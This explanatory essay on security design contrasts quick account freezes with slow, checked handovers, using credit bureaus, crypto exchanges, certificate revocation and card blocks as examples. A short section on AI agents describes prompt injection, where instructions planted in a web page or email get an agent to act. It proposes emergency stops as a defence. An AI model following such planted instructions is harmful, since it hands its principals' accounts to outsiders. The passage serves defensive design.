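# Freezing fast and handing over slowly: a design principle for accounts and AI agents

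## What it means to freeze an account and to hand it over

Banks, exchanges, email providers and other services that hold something worth stealing tend to freeze an account within seconds at the request of someone who has shown little more than a working login. Before they hand over control to a new person or a new phone, they usually require identity checks and a wait that can last days or weeks. The certificates behind secure websites follow a similar pattern, which could also be used for AI systems that act on people's behalf.

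Suppose a customer of Binance.US, an American cryptocurrency exchange, notices a login from a city she has never visited. She locks her account from the app's security menu in under a minute. According to Binance.US, this pauses all activity and blocks access until she reactivates the account. The same evening, she loses her phone, and with it the app that generates her login codes. To get back in on a new phone, she has to follow the procedure in Binance.US's *How to reset two-factor authentication*: she enters her username and password, then a code from her email, and then has her identity checked against the document she used to verify the account. The review typically takes 48 to 72 hours. Binance.US then blocks withdrawals for another 48 hours, though she can still trade and deposit, so she will typically wait four or five days before she can move her money out.

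She has asked for two different things. A *freeze* suspends what an account can do without giving control of it to anyone. A *handover* gives control to a new person, device or credential. A credential is any password, key, token or device that a system accepts as proof of the right to act. Giving control to someone who claims to be the locked-out owner is a handover even if the claim is true. If she still had her phone, she would need only a *lift*, which ends a freeze so that the same holder can carry on with the same powers.

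Lifting a freeze and handing over an account both feel to the owner like getting the account back, but they differ in who can move the money afterwards. At Binance.US, both begin on the same login screen. Binance.US asks customers who locked their own accounts for the username, the password, the second factor and a photo of a government ID, with no stated waiting period, and sends anyone who lacks the second factor to the reset procedure. Suppose a customer locks her account on Monday, realizes that the strange login was her own, through a VPN, and unlocks it on Tuesday with the same password and phone. Exactly the same people and devices can then make withdrawals as on Monday morning. If someone with a new phone instead contacts the exchange on Tuesday and convinces it that he is the customer, a phone that had no access on Monday can now be used to empty the account.

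Lifting a freeze can still do harm. It gives nobody new powers, but it restores the powers that everyone had before, so a thief who had the customer's password and codes on Monday can use them again on Tuesday. That is a good reason to ask for photo ID before lifting the freeze. Binance (2020), the separately managed international exchange, went further and disabled withdrawals for 48 hours after a customer unlocked an account.

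### Why weak evidence can be enough

Suppose a service receives a request backed only by weak evidence, such as a correct password from an unfamiliar device. There is a case for freezing the account on that evidence but refusing to hand it over.

1. A freeze gives the requester no assets. The money or the mail stays where it was, out of everyone's reach, the requester's included.
2. The owner can undo it. If the request was a mistake or a piece of malice (a *false freeze*), the owner proves who she is, lifts it and has lost some time.
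3. A handover gives the claimant everything the owner had, including the power to change the password and shut her out.
4. Often nobody can undo a handover. The service can restore her login, but it cannot call back cryptocurrency that a thief has sent elsewhere.
5. How sure a service needs to be before it acts depends on what happens if it is wrong. Evidence far too weak for a handover can therefore be plenty for a freeze.

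Suppose, for illustration, that someone who gives the correct password still has a one in five chance of being an impostor. If a service freezes accounts on that evidence, one freeze in five will lock an owner out of her account for a day or so. If it hands accounts over on the same evidence, one in five will go to a thief. Exactly how much evidence to require depends on how much harm each mistake does.

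Delaying a freeze is also more dangerous than delaying a handover. A thief who is already inside an account can drain it in minutes, so the owner may lose the whole balance while a freeze request is checked for an hour. Checking a handover request for that long only makes a genuine claimant wait an hour. A quick freeze helps make that wait tolerable, because the thief can do nothing with the account while it is frozen.

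The delay can also produce evidence. A *waiting period* is a fixed time between a request and its effect, during which others learn of the request and can cancel it. According to Apple's *If you forgot your password and can't sign in*, recovery takes several days or more for someone with no trusted device and no other means of proof, and activity on any device already signed in to the account cancels the request. An owner who still has her phone can therefore stop an impostor just by using it. The same rule can block an honest claimant. If she has an old iPad whose passcode she has forgotten, she has to switch it off, or she may cancel her own recovery. According to Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*, its delay ranges from 6 hours to 30 days, depending on the risk Google sees.

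Singapore's banks have adopted both fast freezing and slow handover. The Star's *Singapore banks to include 'kill switch' to freeze accounts among anti-scam measures* (2022) describes a switch that lets customers freeze their own accounts if they suspect a compromise. It also describes an earlier measure, a delay of at least 12 hours before a new digital token starts to work on a phone. CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud* explains that by October 2024 the central bank's framework for sharing scam losses required financial institutions to impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after activation.

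### The argument from possession

So far, the service still has to guess who is asking. A stronger form of the argument applies when the requester proves possession of the credential they want frozen. The service can then freeze it without knowing who is asking, because either the requester is the owner and wants the freeze, or someone else has obtained the credential and it should be frozen anyway.

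Digital certificates are the best example of this. A website signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and others check its signatures with a public key. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name. Anyone who steals the private key can pose as the site until the certificate expires, so authorities need a way to *revoke* the certificate, or declare it invalid early. Tweedale (2019) made almost exactly the argument above in *Designing revocation self-service for FreeIPA*, while planning a feature for that open-source identity management system.

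The idea is much older. The MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest used it in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), a short paper arguing that authorities should stop publishing lists of revoked certificates. Most of the paper is about stale evidence. Whoever relies on a certificate bears the risk, so that party should decide how recent the evidence must be, and a weekly list takes that decision away. For stolen keys, Rivest proposed that the standard way to declare a key compromised should be to publish a note saying so, signed with the key itself, as users of the encryption program PGP already did. If a key leaks onto the internet, anyone can sign such a note. Rivest imagined a network of bureaus that would collect the notes and certify, for each key registered with them, that they had received no evidence of loss or compromise. A bureau would act even on a note from an anonymous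 email, though Rivest preferred to know the source where possible.

Li and Feigenbaum later defended the lists in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, and one of their worries applies to freezes in general. If revoking one certificate over a stolen key also invalidated every other certificate for that key, any authority could veto the others by issuing its own certificate and then revoking it. They wanted revocation to cancel only the one certificate. Draft wording on a wiki run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, instead requires an authority to revoke every certificate it has issued for a key, whoever the subscriber, when a subscriber proves possession of the private key. Without that proof or other evidence of compromise, the authority must not revoke certificates belonging to anyone but the subscriber who asked. This condition largely answers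 the worry about vetoes, because a request alone cannot invalidate anyone else's certificate.

Under RFC 8555, the standard that many websites use to obtain certificates automatically, anyone who holds a certificate's private key can now revoke the certificate. The standard, *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, 2019), requires the authority's server to treat a revocation request signed with that key as valid, even if the requester has no account. Obtaining a certificate is harder, because the client must sign with its account key and also prove control of the domain name, for instance by placing a particular file on the site.

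Yaron Sheffer objected to the rule on the working group's mailing list in May 2017. He argued that the account key is better guarded, since security staff look after it while the certificate's key may sit on several servers, and he suggested making acceptance optional. Richard Barnes replied that the group had just made it mandatory, to cover an administrator who comes across a certificate and its private key and wants to revoke the certificate but has no access to the account. Sheffer was right about which key is safer, but that seems to support the rule, because a key that sits on several servers is more likely to leak, and whoever finds it needs a way to stop its use. *Revoking Certificates*, published by the large certificate authority Let's Encrypt, explains how anyone who spots a private key in public can revoke the certificates that use it. People who have neither the key nor the issuing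 account must first show that they control every domain name in the certificate, because otherwise they could revoke other people's certificates.

Possession of a key is not enough to justify a handover. In *A Closer Look at Revocation and Key Compromise in Public Key Infrastructures* (1998), David Cooper of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argued that a certificate authority can automatically accept revocation requests signed with the key itself without exposing its customers to sabotage. But some authorities also accepted that signature as proof of identity for renewal. A thief with the key could therefore make a new pair of keys, get a certificate for them in the victim's name, and continue impersonating the victim long after the original certificate expired. Cooper suggested allowing only one online renewal per certificate, so that an owner whose renewal fails learns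 that someone else has already renewed it. If the owner then reports the theft, the authority should revoke the stolen certificate and all later certificates obtained through its renewal.

Revoking a certificate is stronger than freezing an account because revocation is irreversible, as The ISP Column (2022) points out, and the owner has to obtain a new certificate. A website can tolerate this when replacement is quick, but few people would want their bank account permanently closed and have to open a new one.

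Tweedale acknowledged that the argument also has a gap, since an owner who has deleted the key or forgotten its passphrase cannot prove possession of it. The worst case appears in a draft on revocation in OpenPGP, the open standard that grew out of PGP. The draft, published through the IETF, the internet's main standards body, notes that if a thief takes every copy of the key, the owner can no longer create a revocation. Rivest's remedy was to sign the note in advance and keep it somewhere safe. Rivest also asked who besides the owner should be able to declare a key dead, and on what basis, and gave the example of a subscriber who shares a key so that friends can use a paid service for free. The service might hold a signed note in reserve, but Rivest thought it would be better for the subscriber to give the service a narrower permission to report the key as unhealthy, which would also make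 clear who had made the report.

### What the argument takes for granted

Both forms of the argument depend on a freeze doing little harm, which is often the case. But Tweedale reasonably counts a revocation by the wrong person as a denial-of-service attack. A shop whose certificate stops working can lose its customers until it installs another, and a trader shut out during a price crash may lose more than a thief would have taken. The more harm a false freeze would do, the more evidence a service should require before it acts.

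They also assume that a thief never wants a freeze, but Cooper had already described attackers who file revocation requests themselves. The credential is still stolen, and stopping it may still be right, but it no longer follows that the freeze hurts only the thief. An owner who regrets a purchase might also falsely report a key stolen to disown the payment. Cooper's answer was to revoke at once and publish no reason until the authority had checked the story.

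### Agents and principals

An *agent* here is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text. It might answer a person's email, pay invoices or change a company's software. Its *principals* are the people and organisations whose instructions it should follow, such as its user, the firm that deploys it and the developer that built it. An agent needs credentials to do its work, such as a logged-in browser or an access token for a bank, and whoever controls the agent can use them all. An outsider can hijack an agent much as they would an account, by stealing a principal's login and giving orders in the principal's name. They can also use *prompt injection*, which has no close equivalent in ordinary accounts. They plant instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read during a task, and the agent follows them. This requires no stolen password,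 and the bank receives a valid token from the usual machine. Changing the password does little good if the agent then receives the new one. An *emergency stop* does help, because it is a freeze that halts the agent's actions at once, and it need not give the person who triggers it any control over the agent or its accounts. A personal account usually has one holder, but an agent may answer to several principals, and any of them might be the first to notice that something is wrong.

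## How credit freezes are placed and lifted

In the United States, the best-known quick freeze is the credit freeze, which federal law calls a security freeze. Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of people's loans, cards and payments and sell them to lenders. Lenders usually want to see an applicant's file from one of the bureaus before they approve a loan. A thief who knows someone's name, birth date and Social Security number can apply for a loan in that person's name but probably won't get it unless a bureau releases the file.

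A freeze stops a credit bureau from releasing the owner's file to new lenders. According to the US government's guide *How to place or lift a security freeze on your credit report*, this keeps creditors from approving any new account, whether fraudulent or legitimate. The owner has to lift the freeze before she can borrow from a new lender.

A freeze doesn't protect the accounts she already has, so a thief with her card number can still make purchases. Fox Business' *How to freeze your credit and when it makes sense* adds that a thief can still use her Social Security number to file a false tax return or claim medical benefits. Section 1681c-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code lists ten exceptions to a freeze. Her existing bank can still read her file to review her account or raise her credit limit, and insurers, employers and landlords can still use it to assess her. A freeze at one bureau has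 no effect at the other two, so she has to make three requests.

### What the law requires

Before 2018, state laws governed freezes, and bureaus could often charge for them. In September 2017, Equifax announced a breach that turned out to affect some 148 million Americans. The fees then became hard to defend, because people were paying Equifax to protect them from the consequences of its own breach. Equifax (2017) agreed to refund anyone who had paid for a freeze since the evening of the announcement, and waived its fees for placing and removing freezes until 21 November.

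Congress made freezes free nationwide in May 2018. According to the FTC (2018), the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, the new rules took effect on 21 September. The statute sets out the procedure in some detail:

1. The consumer asks the bureau directly and supplies "proper identification". She does not have to give a reason or show that anyone has threatened her.
2. The bureau places the freeze within one business day if she asked by phone or online, and within three business days if she asked by post.
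3. Within five business days of placing it, the bureau sends her a confirmation and explains how to remove the freeze, including how it will check who she is.
4. When she wants the freeze removed, she asks again and supplies "proper identification" again. The bureau then has one hour if she asked by phone or online, and three business days if she asked by post.

She can also have the freeze lifted for a period she chooses, such as the week she is shopping for a mortgage. Otherwise it stays until she asks for its removal, unless she obtained it by misrepresenting a material fact. In that case the bureau must remove it, but has to notify her in writing first.

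Parents can freeze the file of a child under 16, and guardians can do the same for an incapacitated adult. They must prove both identities and their authority to act, for instance with a birth certificate or a court order. If the child has no file, the bureau must create a record to freeze. The deadlines are the same as for a freeze on one's own file. From the age of 16, the child can ask for the freeze to be removed herself.

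The law also offers a milder measure, the *fraud alert*. The bureau still releases the file, but with a warning, and the lender must take reasonable steps to check the applicant's identity before opening an account. A consumer needs to ask only one bureau, which must pass the request on to the other two. Although an alert is milder than a freeze, she must assert in good faith that she suspects fraud to get one, which a freeze doesn't require. This may be because an alert creates work for lenders. A lender who encounters a freeze can treat the application as incomplete, so most of the inconvenience falls on the person who asked for the freeze.

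An ordinary alert lasts a year, up from 90 days before the 2018 law. Someone who submits an identity theft report can get a seven-year alert, and the bureau must also keep her off its lists for unsolicited credit offers for the first five years. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, found that from about 2016 to 2020 TransUnion had failed to keep some potential identity theft victims and active-duty soldiers off these lists. The agency's order, which also covered other failures, required TransUnion to pay $3 million to consumers and $5 million in penalties.

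### A lift that is faster than the freeze

Under the statute, a bureau has more time to place a freeze than to lift one. If a customer asks for a freeze online on a Friday evening, the bureau could wait until Monday to place it, but it would have only an hour to lift a freeze if she asked for that instead. Judged by these legal deadlines, credit freezes are a poor example of a system that freezes quickly and restores access slowly.

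The quick lift makes it practical to keep a credit file frozen. Suppose a woman finds a used car on a Saturday and needs a loan for it. If lifting her freeze took three days, she might lose the car, and she might not bother to freeze her file again. With a one-hour lift, she can leave the file frozen for years and open it only when she wants to borrow. A quick lift also limits the harm from a false freeze, since she can undo it in about an hour if the bureau accepts her identification.

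Lifting a credit freeze is riskier than lifting a freeze on a bank account. Unfreezing a bank account only restores access to those who had it before, but lifting a credit freeze lets any new lender see the file, including one that has just received an application from a thief. The thief needs the file open only long enough to get the loan and doesn't have to keep control of anything at the bureau.

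A mistaken lift may leave the owner with loans she never took out, whereas a mistaken freeze may only delay her by an hour. The statute nevertheless requires "proper identification" in both cases, and its one-hour deadline leaves almost no room for a waiting period in which she could object. In practice, her protection depends on whether the bureau can tell her apart from someone who has bought her personal details. Online, it mostly depends on how hard it is to take over her login at the bureau, because whoever has the login can request the lift. Taking over the login is therefore the handover that a bureau would need to make slow and difficult.

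### PINs that thieves could work out or request

For years, the bureaus protected freezes with PINs. According to Equifax's *A Progress Update for Consumers* (2017), people who froze their files online saw a ten-digit PIN on the screen and were supposed to print it, while people who applied by phone or post received one in the mail. A PIN is a sensible safeguard because it is a secret used only to lift the freeze, so a thief who has bought a stolen Social Security number should not have it.

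Equifax's PINs were not really secret, because each was just the date and time of the freeze, as Naked Security's *Equifax* (2017) explained days after the company announced its breach. Someone who froze her file at 5 p.m. on 8 September 2017 would get the PIN 0908171700. The practice appeared to be at least a decade old.

A random ten-digit PIN has ten billion possible values, but a PIN made from the date and time of a freeze has only 1,440 if the thief knows the date, one for each minute of the day. If a website allows ten guesses per person, a thief would have to try about a billion people to expect one correct guess at a random PIN. If the PINs are timestamps, he could expect to unlock about seven files for every thousand people who froze theirs on a day he knows, and more if he skips the hours when most people are asleep. In September 2017 the day was fairly easy to guess, because so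 many people rushed to freeze their files after the announcement. Naked Security pointed out that any computer log showing when a customer placed her freeze effectively contained her PIN.

Equifax said it was confident in the system but would switch to random PINs within 24 hours. In *Important Consumer Information*, it then promised a random PIN to everyone placing a freeze. Naked Security had also asked for new PINs for people who had frozen their files in earlier years.

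Experian's problem was its web page for customers who had forgotten their PIN, and random PINs would not have solved it. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the page required little more than the kind of information that had leaked from Equifax. The Los Angeles Times' *Experian flaw reveals PINs protecting credit data* (2018) reported an even easier method. Anyone who answered "none of the above" to the page's security questions got the PIN, even if the correct answers were among the options. The form also accepted an email address that had no connection to the customer's account. Mike Litt, a campaigner at the consumer group U.S. PIRG, retrieved his own PIN this way.

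Thieves also used the page. Fox Business' *Thieves break Experian’s credit freeze, 'thaw' accounts* retells a case Krebs reported in 2021. A software engineer had frozen his files at all three bureaus after thieves tried to open several accounts in his name. Someone then requested his PIN from Experian's website, unfroze his Experian file and applied for credit.

Meanwhile, Equifax had stopped asking for the PIN online. In March 2019, Krebs (2019) had to create an account on a new website, myEquifax, to manage his existing freeze. He gave his Social Security number, his date of birth and an old email address, which the site never verified. He answered four multiple-choice questions. Three were about debts he had never had, so the answer was "none of the above", and the fourth asked for the name of his last mortgage company. The site then let him lift the freeze temporarily without his PIN.

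An Equifax spokesperson told Krebs that this was deliberate, because customers had wanted to manage their freezes without a PIN. That was a reasonable request, since someone who has lost an old PIN can't manage her freeze until the bureau gives her another way in. But Equifax still required the PIN by phone and post, which gave little protection when a thief could use the website instead. When Krebs tried to register again from another computer, he got a message that a profile already existed. The easy route was apparently open only to people without an account, so he advised readers to create one before a thief did.

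Equifax has since dropped PINs. *What should I do if I was previously issued a 10-digit security freeze PIN?* directs customers to manage a freeze online through myEquifax, by phone or by post. Callers give some personal information, then either receive a code by text message or answer questions based on their credit report.

### Taking over an account by registering again

Creating an account early did not always protect Experian's customers. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported on two readers who had lost control of their Experian accounts despite using strong, unique passwords. One of them, a software engineer named John Turner, had opened his account to freeze his credit file. He learned of the takeover when Experian emailed him that the email address on his account had changed. He could not reset the password because the reset link would have gone to the thief. When he phoned, Experian asked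 for his PIN and the answers to his secret questions, but the thief had changed those too.

Krebs then tested the process on his own account, using a different computer and internet address than he had used originally. He registered as a new customer with his Social Security number, date of birth and a new email address, and answered several multiple-choice questions that relied almost entirely on public records. Experian replaced the email address on his existing account without checking that he could read mail at the new one or asking for approval through the old one. It let him choose a new PIN and secret questions, then reminded him that his file was frozen and offered to lift the freeze.

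Experian sent a notice to the old address, but only after the change had taken effect. The owner could not use the notice to cancel the change, because it told her either to sign in, which she could no longer do, or to write to an address that sent back an automatic reply saying nobody monitored it. A notice works as a safeguard only if the change has not yet taken effect or the owner can quickly reverse it.

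When Krebs tried the same thing at TransUnion and Equifax, both told him he already had an account and sent him to their password reset process. Experian called the two readers' cases isolated incidents and said it also ran checks that customers could not see. Those checks did not stop Krebs, but a few cases and one test cannot show how often thieves succeeded.

KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported in November that the method still worked. This time someone had taken over Krebs's own account, and he could get it back only by registering again. Experian asked him for a mobile number but let him skip that step. Only two of the five security questions concerned his real history, and both were about old addresses that anyone could find online. Two readers repeated the test successfully, one of them twice in a week. An Experian spokesperson said that customers could turn on an extra verification step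 at each login. But one of the readers found that after he re-registered with a different phone number, the codes went to the new number, so the extra step did not prevent a takeover by re-registration.

Some victims seem to have faced longer waits than the thieves did. In a comment under the 2022 article, a reader called Tom wrote that a thief had entered too many wrong answers, so Experian made Tom wait 72 hours before he could answer the questions and recover his account. Another reader, Matt, wrote that he also had to wait 72 hours because someone had already registered with his Social Security number. When he froze his file by phone, he wrote, the thief immediately unfroze it online. Nobody has checked these comments, but they fit the process that Krebs tested. A waiting period that starts only after a thief has taken over an account protects the thief by delaying the owner's recovery.

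Part of the problem may be that the bureaus' main customers are lenders. Consumers cannot choose which bureaus keep files on them. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Krebs that Experian had no real incentive to do better for consumers unless lenders took their business elsewhere. He argued that lenders would have some reason to do so, because they bear the loss when a thief lifts a freeze and takes out a loan.

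### Slowing down the change of login

By late 2023, Equifax and TransUnion were sending a code to the email address or phone number on file before they let anyone change an existing account. This is a good check because a thief with only a Social Security number can't receive the code. But an owner who has lost access to both her old phone and her old email address needs another way in. A bureau could make that route slower by sending a notice to the old address and waiting several days before activating the new login.

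The one-hour rule seems to allow a delay in changing the email address on a login, since the rule applies to lifting a freeze and the freeze provisions set no deadline for email changes. A customer in a hurry could still get her freeze lifted within the hour by proving her identity another way, such as by phone.

But that is only safe if the phone line is as secure as the website, and recently TransUnion's was not. Criminal Law Library Blog's *How Secure are Private Records Held by Major Credit Bureaus?* summarises a December 2025 Washington Post article by Shira Ovide about tests that the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) ran over several months. PIRG's staff persuaded TransUnion's phone agents to reset a password and change the contact details on an account, often with little more than a Social Security number and some other personal details. Ovide did the same with her own account,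 and the agent didn't ask for the PIN or the security question she had set up. TransUnion said that it changed its procedures after she passed on the findings in September. When PIRG tried again, the agents asked for additional proof in most cases, but not all.

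## How card blocks and exchange locks work

A credit freeze can stay in place for years because most people seldom apply for a loan. Few people could leave a bank card or a trading account frozen for that long, so banks and exchanges have to think harder about how customers regain access. Some let the customer undo a freeze with one tap. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken lets customers set themselves a wait of up to 30 days.

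### Blocking a card or reporting it stolen

Many banking apps have a switch that blocks a card. When the cardholder logs in and taps it, the bank starts declining new purchases almost at once. If she finds the card, she can tap again to unblock it. A thief with only the card can't lift the block, but one who can get into her banking app usually can.

The block works because a shop's terminal normally needs the bank's approval before it accepts a card. Some payments may still go through. Many banks allow subscriptions and other regular charges, so that a customer who has mislaid her card doesn't lose her insurance. A purchase approved before the block will still appear on her statement, and a terminal that works offline, as some do on planes, may accept the card without the bank's approval. Transfers and direct debits don't use the card, so blocking it doesn't stop a thief who has logged in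 to the account.

Reporting a card stolen is more like revoking a certificate. The bank permanently cancels the card and sends a new one with a different number. Even if the holder finds the old card an hour later, she has to wait for the new one and may have to give its number to every company that charges her regularly. Sending the replacement is a handover, because the new card is a new credential. A caller who pretends to be her gains little from the cancellation but a great deal if the bank sends him the new card. The bank can therefore accept the report on little evidence, as long as it posts the card to the address it already has and carefully checks any recent change of address.

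In the European Union, the main rules come from *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called PSD2. Article 70 requires banks and other payment providers to offer a way to report a lost or stolen card at any time. Reporting must be free, though the provider may charge what it costs to replace the card. After receiving the report, the provider must prevent all further use of the card. For 18 months afterwards, it must also give the customer, on request, a way to prove that she made the report.

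That proof can be worth a lot of money. Under Article 74, once a customer has reported her card stolen, she doesn't pay for anything the thief does with it afterward, unless she acted fraudulently herself. If she reports the theft at 9:00 and the thief spends €2,000 at 9:20, she doesn't bear the loss. This gives the bank a financial reason to act on reports quickly. Tapping the switch in the app may not count as a report, so a customer who knows her card has been stolen should both tap the switch and report the theft.

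Under Article 70, customers must also be able to ask the bank at any time to unblock a card that the bank itself has blocked. In the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, these duties still apply to the European part of a payment when only one of the two providers is in the EU, so a French customer keeps these protections when shopping in New York. The European Commission has since proposed amending the directive.

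### Locking an exchange account

Lifting a lock quickly is riskier for an exchange than for a bank, because a bank can often reverse a card payment but nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. According to a Binance help page (2018, updated June 2024), any logged-in customer can disable her account with a few taps. To reopen it, she has to contact customer support and wait at least two hours, even if she disabled it by mistake. Even this short wait stops a thief who is in the account at the same time from simply reversing the lock.

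Binance.US, which states no minimum wait, warns that the state may take an account's balance as unclaimed property after three years without activity. Customers can normally prevent this by logging in occasionally. A customer who has locked her account has to reactivate it first, so she probably shouldn't leave it locked for years.

After a breach in 2025, Coinbase, the largest American exchange, advised customers who noticed anything odd to "Lock First, Ask Questions Later" by locking the account in the app and then emailing the security team. Its *Notice of Data Breach* said that people working at its overseas support sites had improperly accessed customer records and might have passed them on. The records held no passwords, but they could include names, addresses, balances and images of identity documents, which would help a caller pass for a Coinbase employee. Coinbase also began to require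 extra ID checks on large withdrawals from flagged accounts, which slows down a thief even if the owner has noticed nothing.

If a thief changes a customer's password, she can't log in to use an in-app lock. In 2021, Coinbase added a phone line for victims of account takeovers, alongside its existing ways to lock an account. Coinbase said in its announcement, reposted by Cryptohopper as *Continuing our commitment to customers*, that takeovers affected less than 0.01% of its customers, which could still be nearly 1,000 people for every ten million customers.

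Smaller exchanges differ in how much proof they require to lock an account. CoinJar asks the customer to answer security questions and then applies the lock immediately. She can still log in, see her balance and change her password, but she can't buy, sell, send or withdraw anything, and incoming money waits until she unlocks the account. Unchained, which holds bitcoin for its clients, lets them lock an account from its mobile app but won't unlock it until its support team has verified them by video. Coins.ph's *How to Activate Your Account's Security Lock* describes a stricter rule that requires a customer to pass a face scan and multi-factor authentication before she can place the lock. This makes it hard for anyone else to lock her out, but if a thief has replaced her login codes with his own, she may fail the check and be unable to lock the account herself.

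### Holds after a change of credential

Most exchanges also impose a short freeze of their own when a customer changes her account credentials. The Dutch exchange Bitvavo blocks crypto withdrawals for 24 hours after someone changes the email address or phone number, or resets the password or two-factor codes (*Why are my crypto withdrawals temporarily blocked?*). Binance (2020) suspends withdrawals for 24 to 48 hours after changes such as a new password, and nobody can end the suspension early.

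A lost phone takes longer to sort out. Binance (2024, updated December 2025) has the customer enter her password, select the devices she has lost and verify herself with any she still has. If staff review the request, they may take up to 48 hours. After the reset, Binance disables withdrawals and payments for 48 hours. It also stops her from selling directly to other users, which makes sense because a thief could otherwise sell the coins for cash instead of withdrawing them.

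Coinbase has used similar waiting periods. According to *2-step verification troubleshooting*, an older help page for its former Coinbase Pro platform, a customer who has lost both her phone and her number must submit her password, photos of both sides of an ID and a photo of her face. The review can take up to 48 hours, and she may then be unable to send crypto for another 24. If she still has the old number, she can log in with a code sent to it and add the new one. The page lists no waiting period for this.

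She may upload the ID photos from saved files, but she has to take the photo of her face live on a webcam. The 2025 breach showed that someone could get images of her passport from a dishonest support worker. He could upload them as easily as she could, but he would still need her password and a live face that matched the passport.

Kraken's hold is narrower. After a password change, it imposes a 24-hour delay only on withdrawals to new or updated addresses, so the owner can still send coins to addresses she had already added. This exception is sensible, because a thief gains nothing by sending the owner's coins to her own wallet. But a thief who already knows the password doesn't need to change it, and so can avoid triggering the hold.

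### A lock on the settings

Kraken's *What is the Global Settings Lock (GSL)?* describes a way to close this gap. The owner turns the lock on in advance, after setting up the account the way she wants it. From then on, nobody who logs in can add a withdrawal address or a bank account, change the email address or password, or add or change two-factor codes. The lock also hides the pages with security settings and documents. Balances and trading history stay visible. Kraken's list of blocked actions doesn't include trading or withdrawals to existing addresses, so the account remains usable while the lock freezes only the changes that would help someone take it over.

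To remove the lock, the owner makes a request in her settings and waits. She chose the length of the wait, from 24 hours to 30 days, and Kraken's *I can't unlock my account settings* gives the default as 72 hours. Kraken emails her as soon as anyone makes the request. In Kraken's example, a thief logs in to an account with a seven-day wait, finds that he can't add his Bitcoin address and asks to unlock the settings. The owner then has seven days to sign in, lock the settings again and contact support.

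Kraken's support staff can't shorten the wait, so a thief can't talk them into lifting the lock, as PIRG's testers talked TransUnion's agents into resetting a password. Staff can't help an owner in a hurry either, so Kraken's *Setting up the Global Settings Lock (GSL)* advises customers to first create a Master Key, a separate password or hardware security key that removes the lock at once, for the owner or for anyone who steals it. Nobody can add or change a Master Key while the lock is on, since a thief could otherwise create one and skip the wait.

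An owner can also set the wait to zero days, which Kraken treats as forever. If she has no Master Key, she then has to ask support to remove the lock, and Kraken warns that this takes a considerable time.

Kraken's safeguard depends heavily on email. A thief who controls the owner's mailbox can delete the warning and wait out the seven days. Kraken's *What is a Master Key?* describes a partial remedy. Customers can require the key for password resets, so the thief can't get into the exchange account through the mailbox alone. But if he also has the owner's password and login codes, she will learn of the unlock request only if she happens to check the account.

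### Singapore requires both halves

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which came into force on 16 December 2024, requires banks to offer the kill switch and impose the 12-hour cooling-off period, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. *Singapore to implement shared responsibility framework for phishing scams*, by the law firm Reed Smith, adds that the cooling-off period also applies after a login on a new device, and that banks must prevent high-risk activities until it ends. Banks must also alert the customer in real time and keep a reporting channel open around the clock.

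The kill switch and the 12-hour delay are more useful together than apart. Suppose a thief tricks a customer out of her login details and activates a token on his own phone at 11 p.m., while she is asleep. The delay stops him from doing anything high-risk until 11 a.m., so when she sees the alert at 7 a.m., she still has time to stop him. She can use the kill switch immediately instead of spending the next four hours trying to reach someone at the bank.

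A further duty covers customers who don't notice a scam in time. If scammers are rapidly draining a significant sum from an account, the bank must either block the transaction until it has contacted the customer and she has confirmed the payment, or notify her and block or hold the transaction for 24 hours. Baker McKenzie notes that banks got six more months to comply with this duty because it was added late.

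The framework covers only some scams. According to Reed Smith, the exclusions include malware and payments that the customer authorised herself. A 12-hour delay on new tokens wouldn't help much with authorised payments, because a customer who believes a scammer's story makes the transfer with her existing token.

### When the holder is the risk

Many British banks let customers block card payments to gambling companies. A customer can switch the block on at once, but at many banks, after switching it off, she has to wait before she can gamble with the card again. The delay is meant to protect her from her own impulse, not to stop thieves. An identity check couldn't do this, because the person asking to lift the block is the cardholder.

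Researchers at the University of Bristol have studied how long this delay should be. *Lessons learnt so far on spending controls for gambling transactions*, written by the Personal Finance Research Centre before April 2020, found delays of 24 hours at HSBC and Cashplus, 48 hours at Monzo and Lloyds Banking Group, and none at some other banks. *Bank card gambling blockers* (Collings, Collard and Evans, 2020) reported that five of the eight firms offering blocks had a delay, and compared the other three firms' blocks to a light switch rather than a lock. Barclays had just announced a 72-hour delay.

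The Bristol team combined data from banks with more than 100 interviews and surveys of people with experience of gambling. They concluded that blocks can help people control their spending but need a delay to be effective. Nearly 60% of the respondents with experience of gambling thought the delay should be longer than 48 hours. The researchers asked the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, to recommend a delay of at least 48 hours and to make blocks standard on all cards. They also considered switching blocks on by default and sending alerts about gambling to a friend or relative.

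The survey is good evidence of what gamblers wanted, and Barclays had heard much the same from its own customers. But it doesn't show how much more gambling a 72-hour delay prevents than a 48-hour one, because that would require comparing what customers did under each. The researchers also estimated that debit card blocks were available for only about 60% of personal current accounts, and that this would rise to about 90% if Santander and the Royal Bank of Scotland Group offered them to all their debit card customers.

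Binance has applied the same idea to robbery. The company's announcement, *Binance Introduces “Withdraw Protection,” a New User-Controlled Security Feature for Asset Protection* (The Wire, 2026), describes a lock that stops customers from withdrawing crypto from the exchange for one to seven days. According to *CRYPTO THEFT*, a post by the user DivineBNB on Binance's own site, the lock is mainly meant to protect people whom a robber might force to open the app and transfer their funds. Face scans don't prevent this, because the victim can pass them. The lock lasts two days by default, and customers can keep trading during that time. Neither the customer nor Binance's staff can end it sooner unless the customer chose beforehand to allow early unlocking.

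DivineBNB argues that robbers will leave such a customer alone because she can truthfully tell them that she can't pay. They have to believe her, but she may be able to prove it by showing them the app, which has an unlock button only for customers who allowed early unlocking. A determined gang might still hold her until the lock expires, and the account is open to any robber who arrives after that.

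### Which step each system delays

The freezes in this table all take effect almost immediately. They differ in what the customer can still do and in which step involves a wait.

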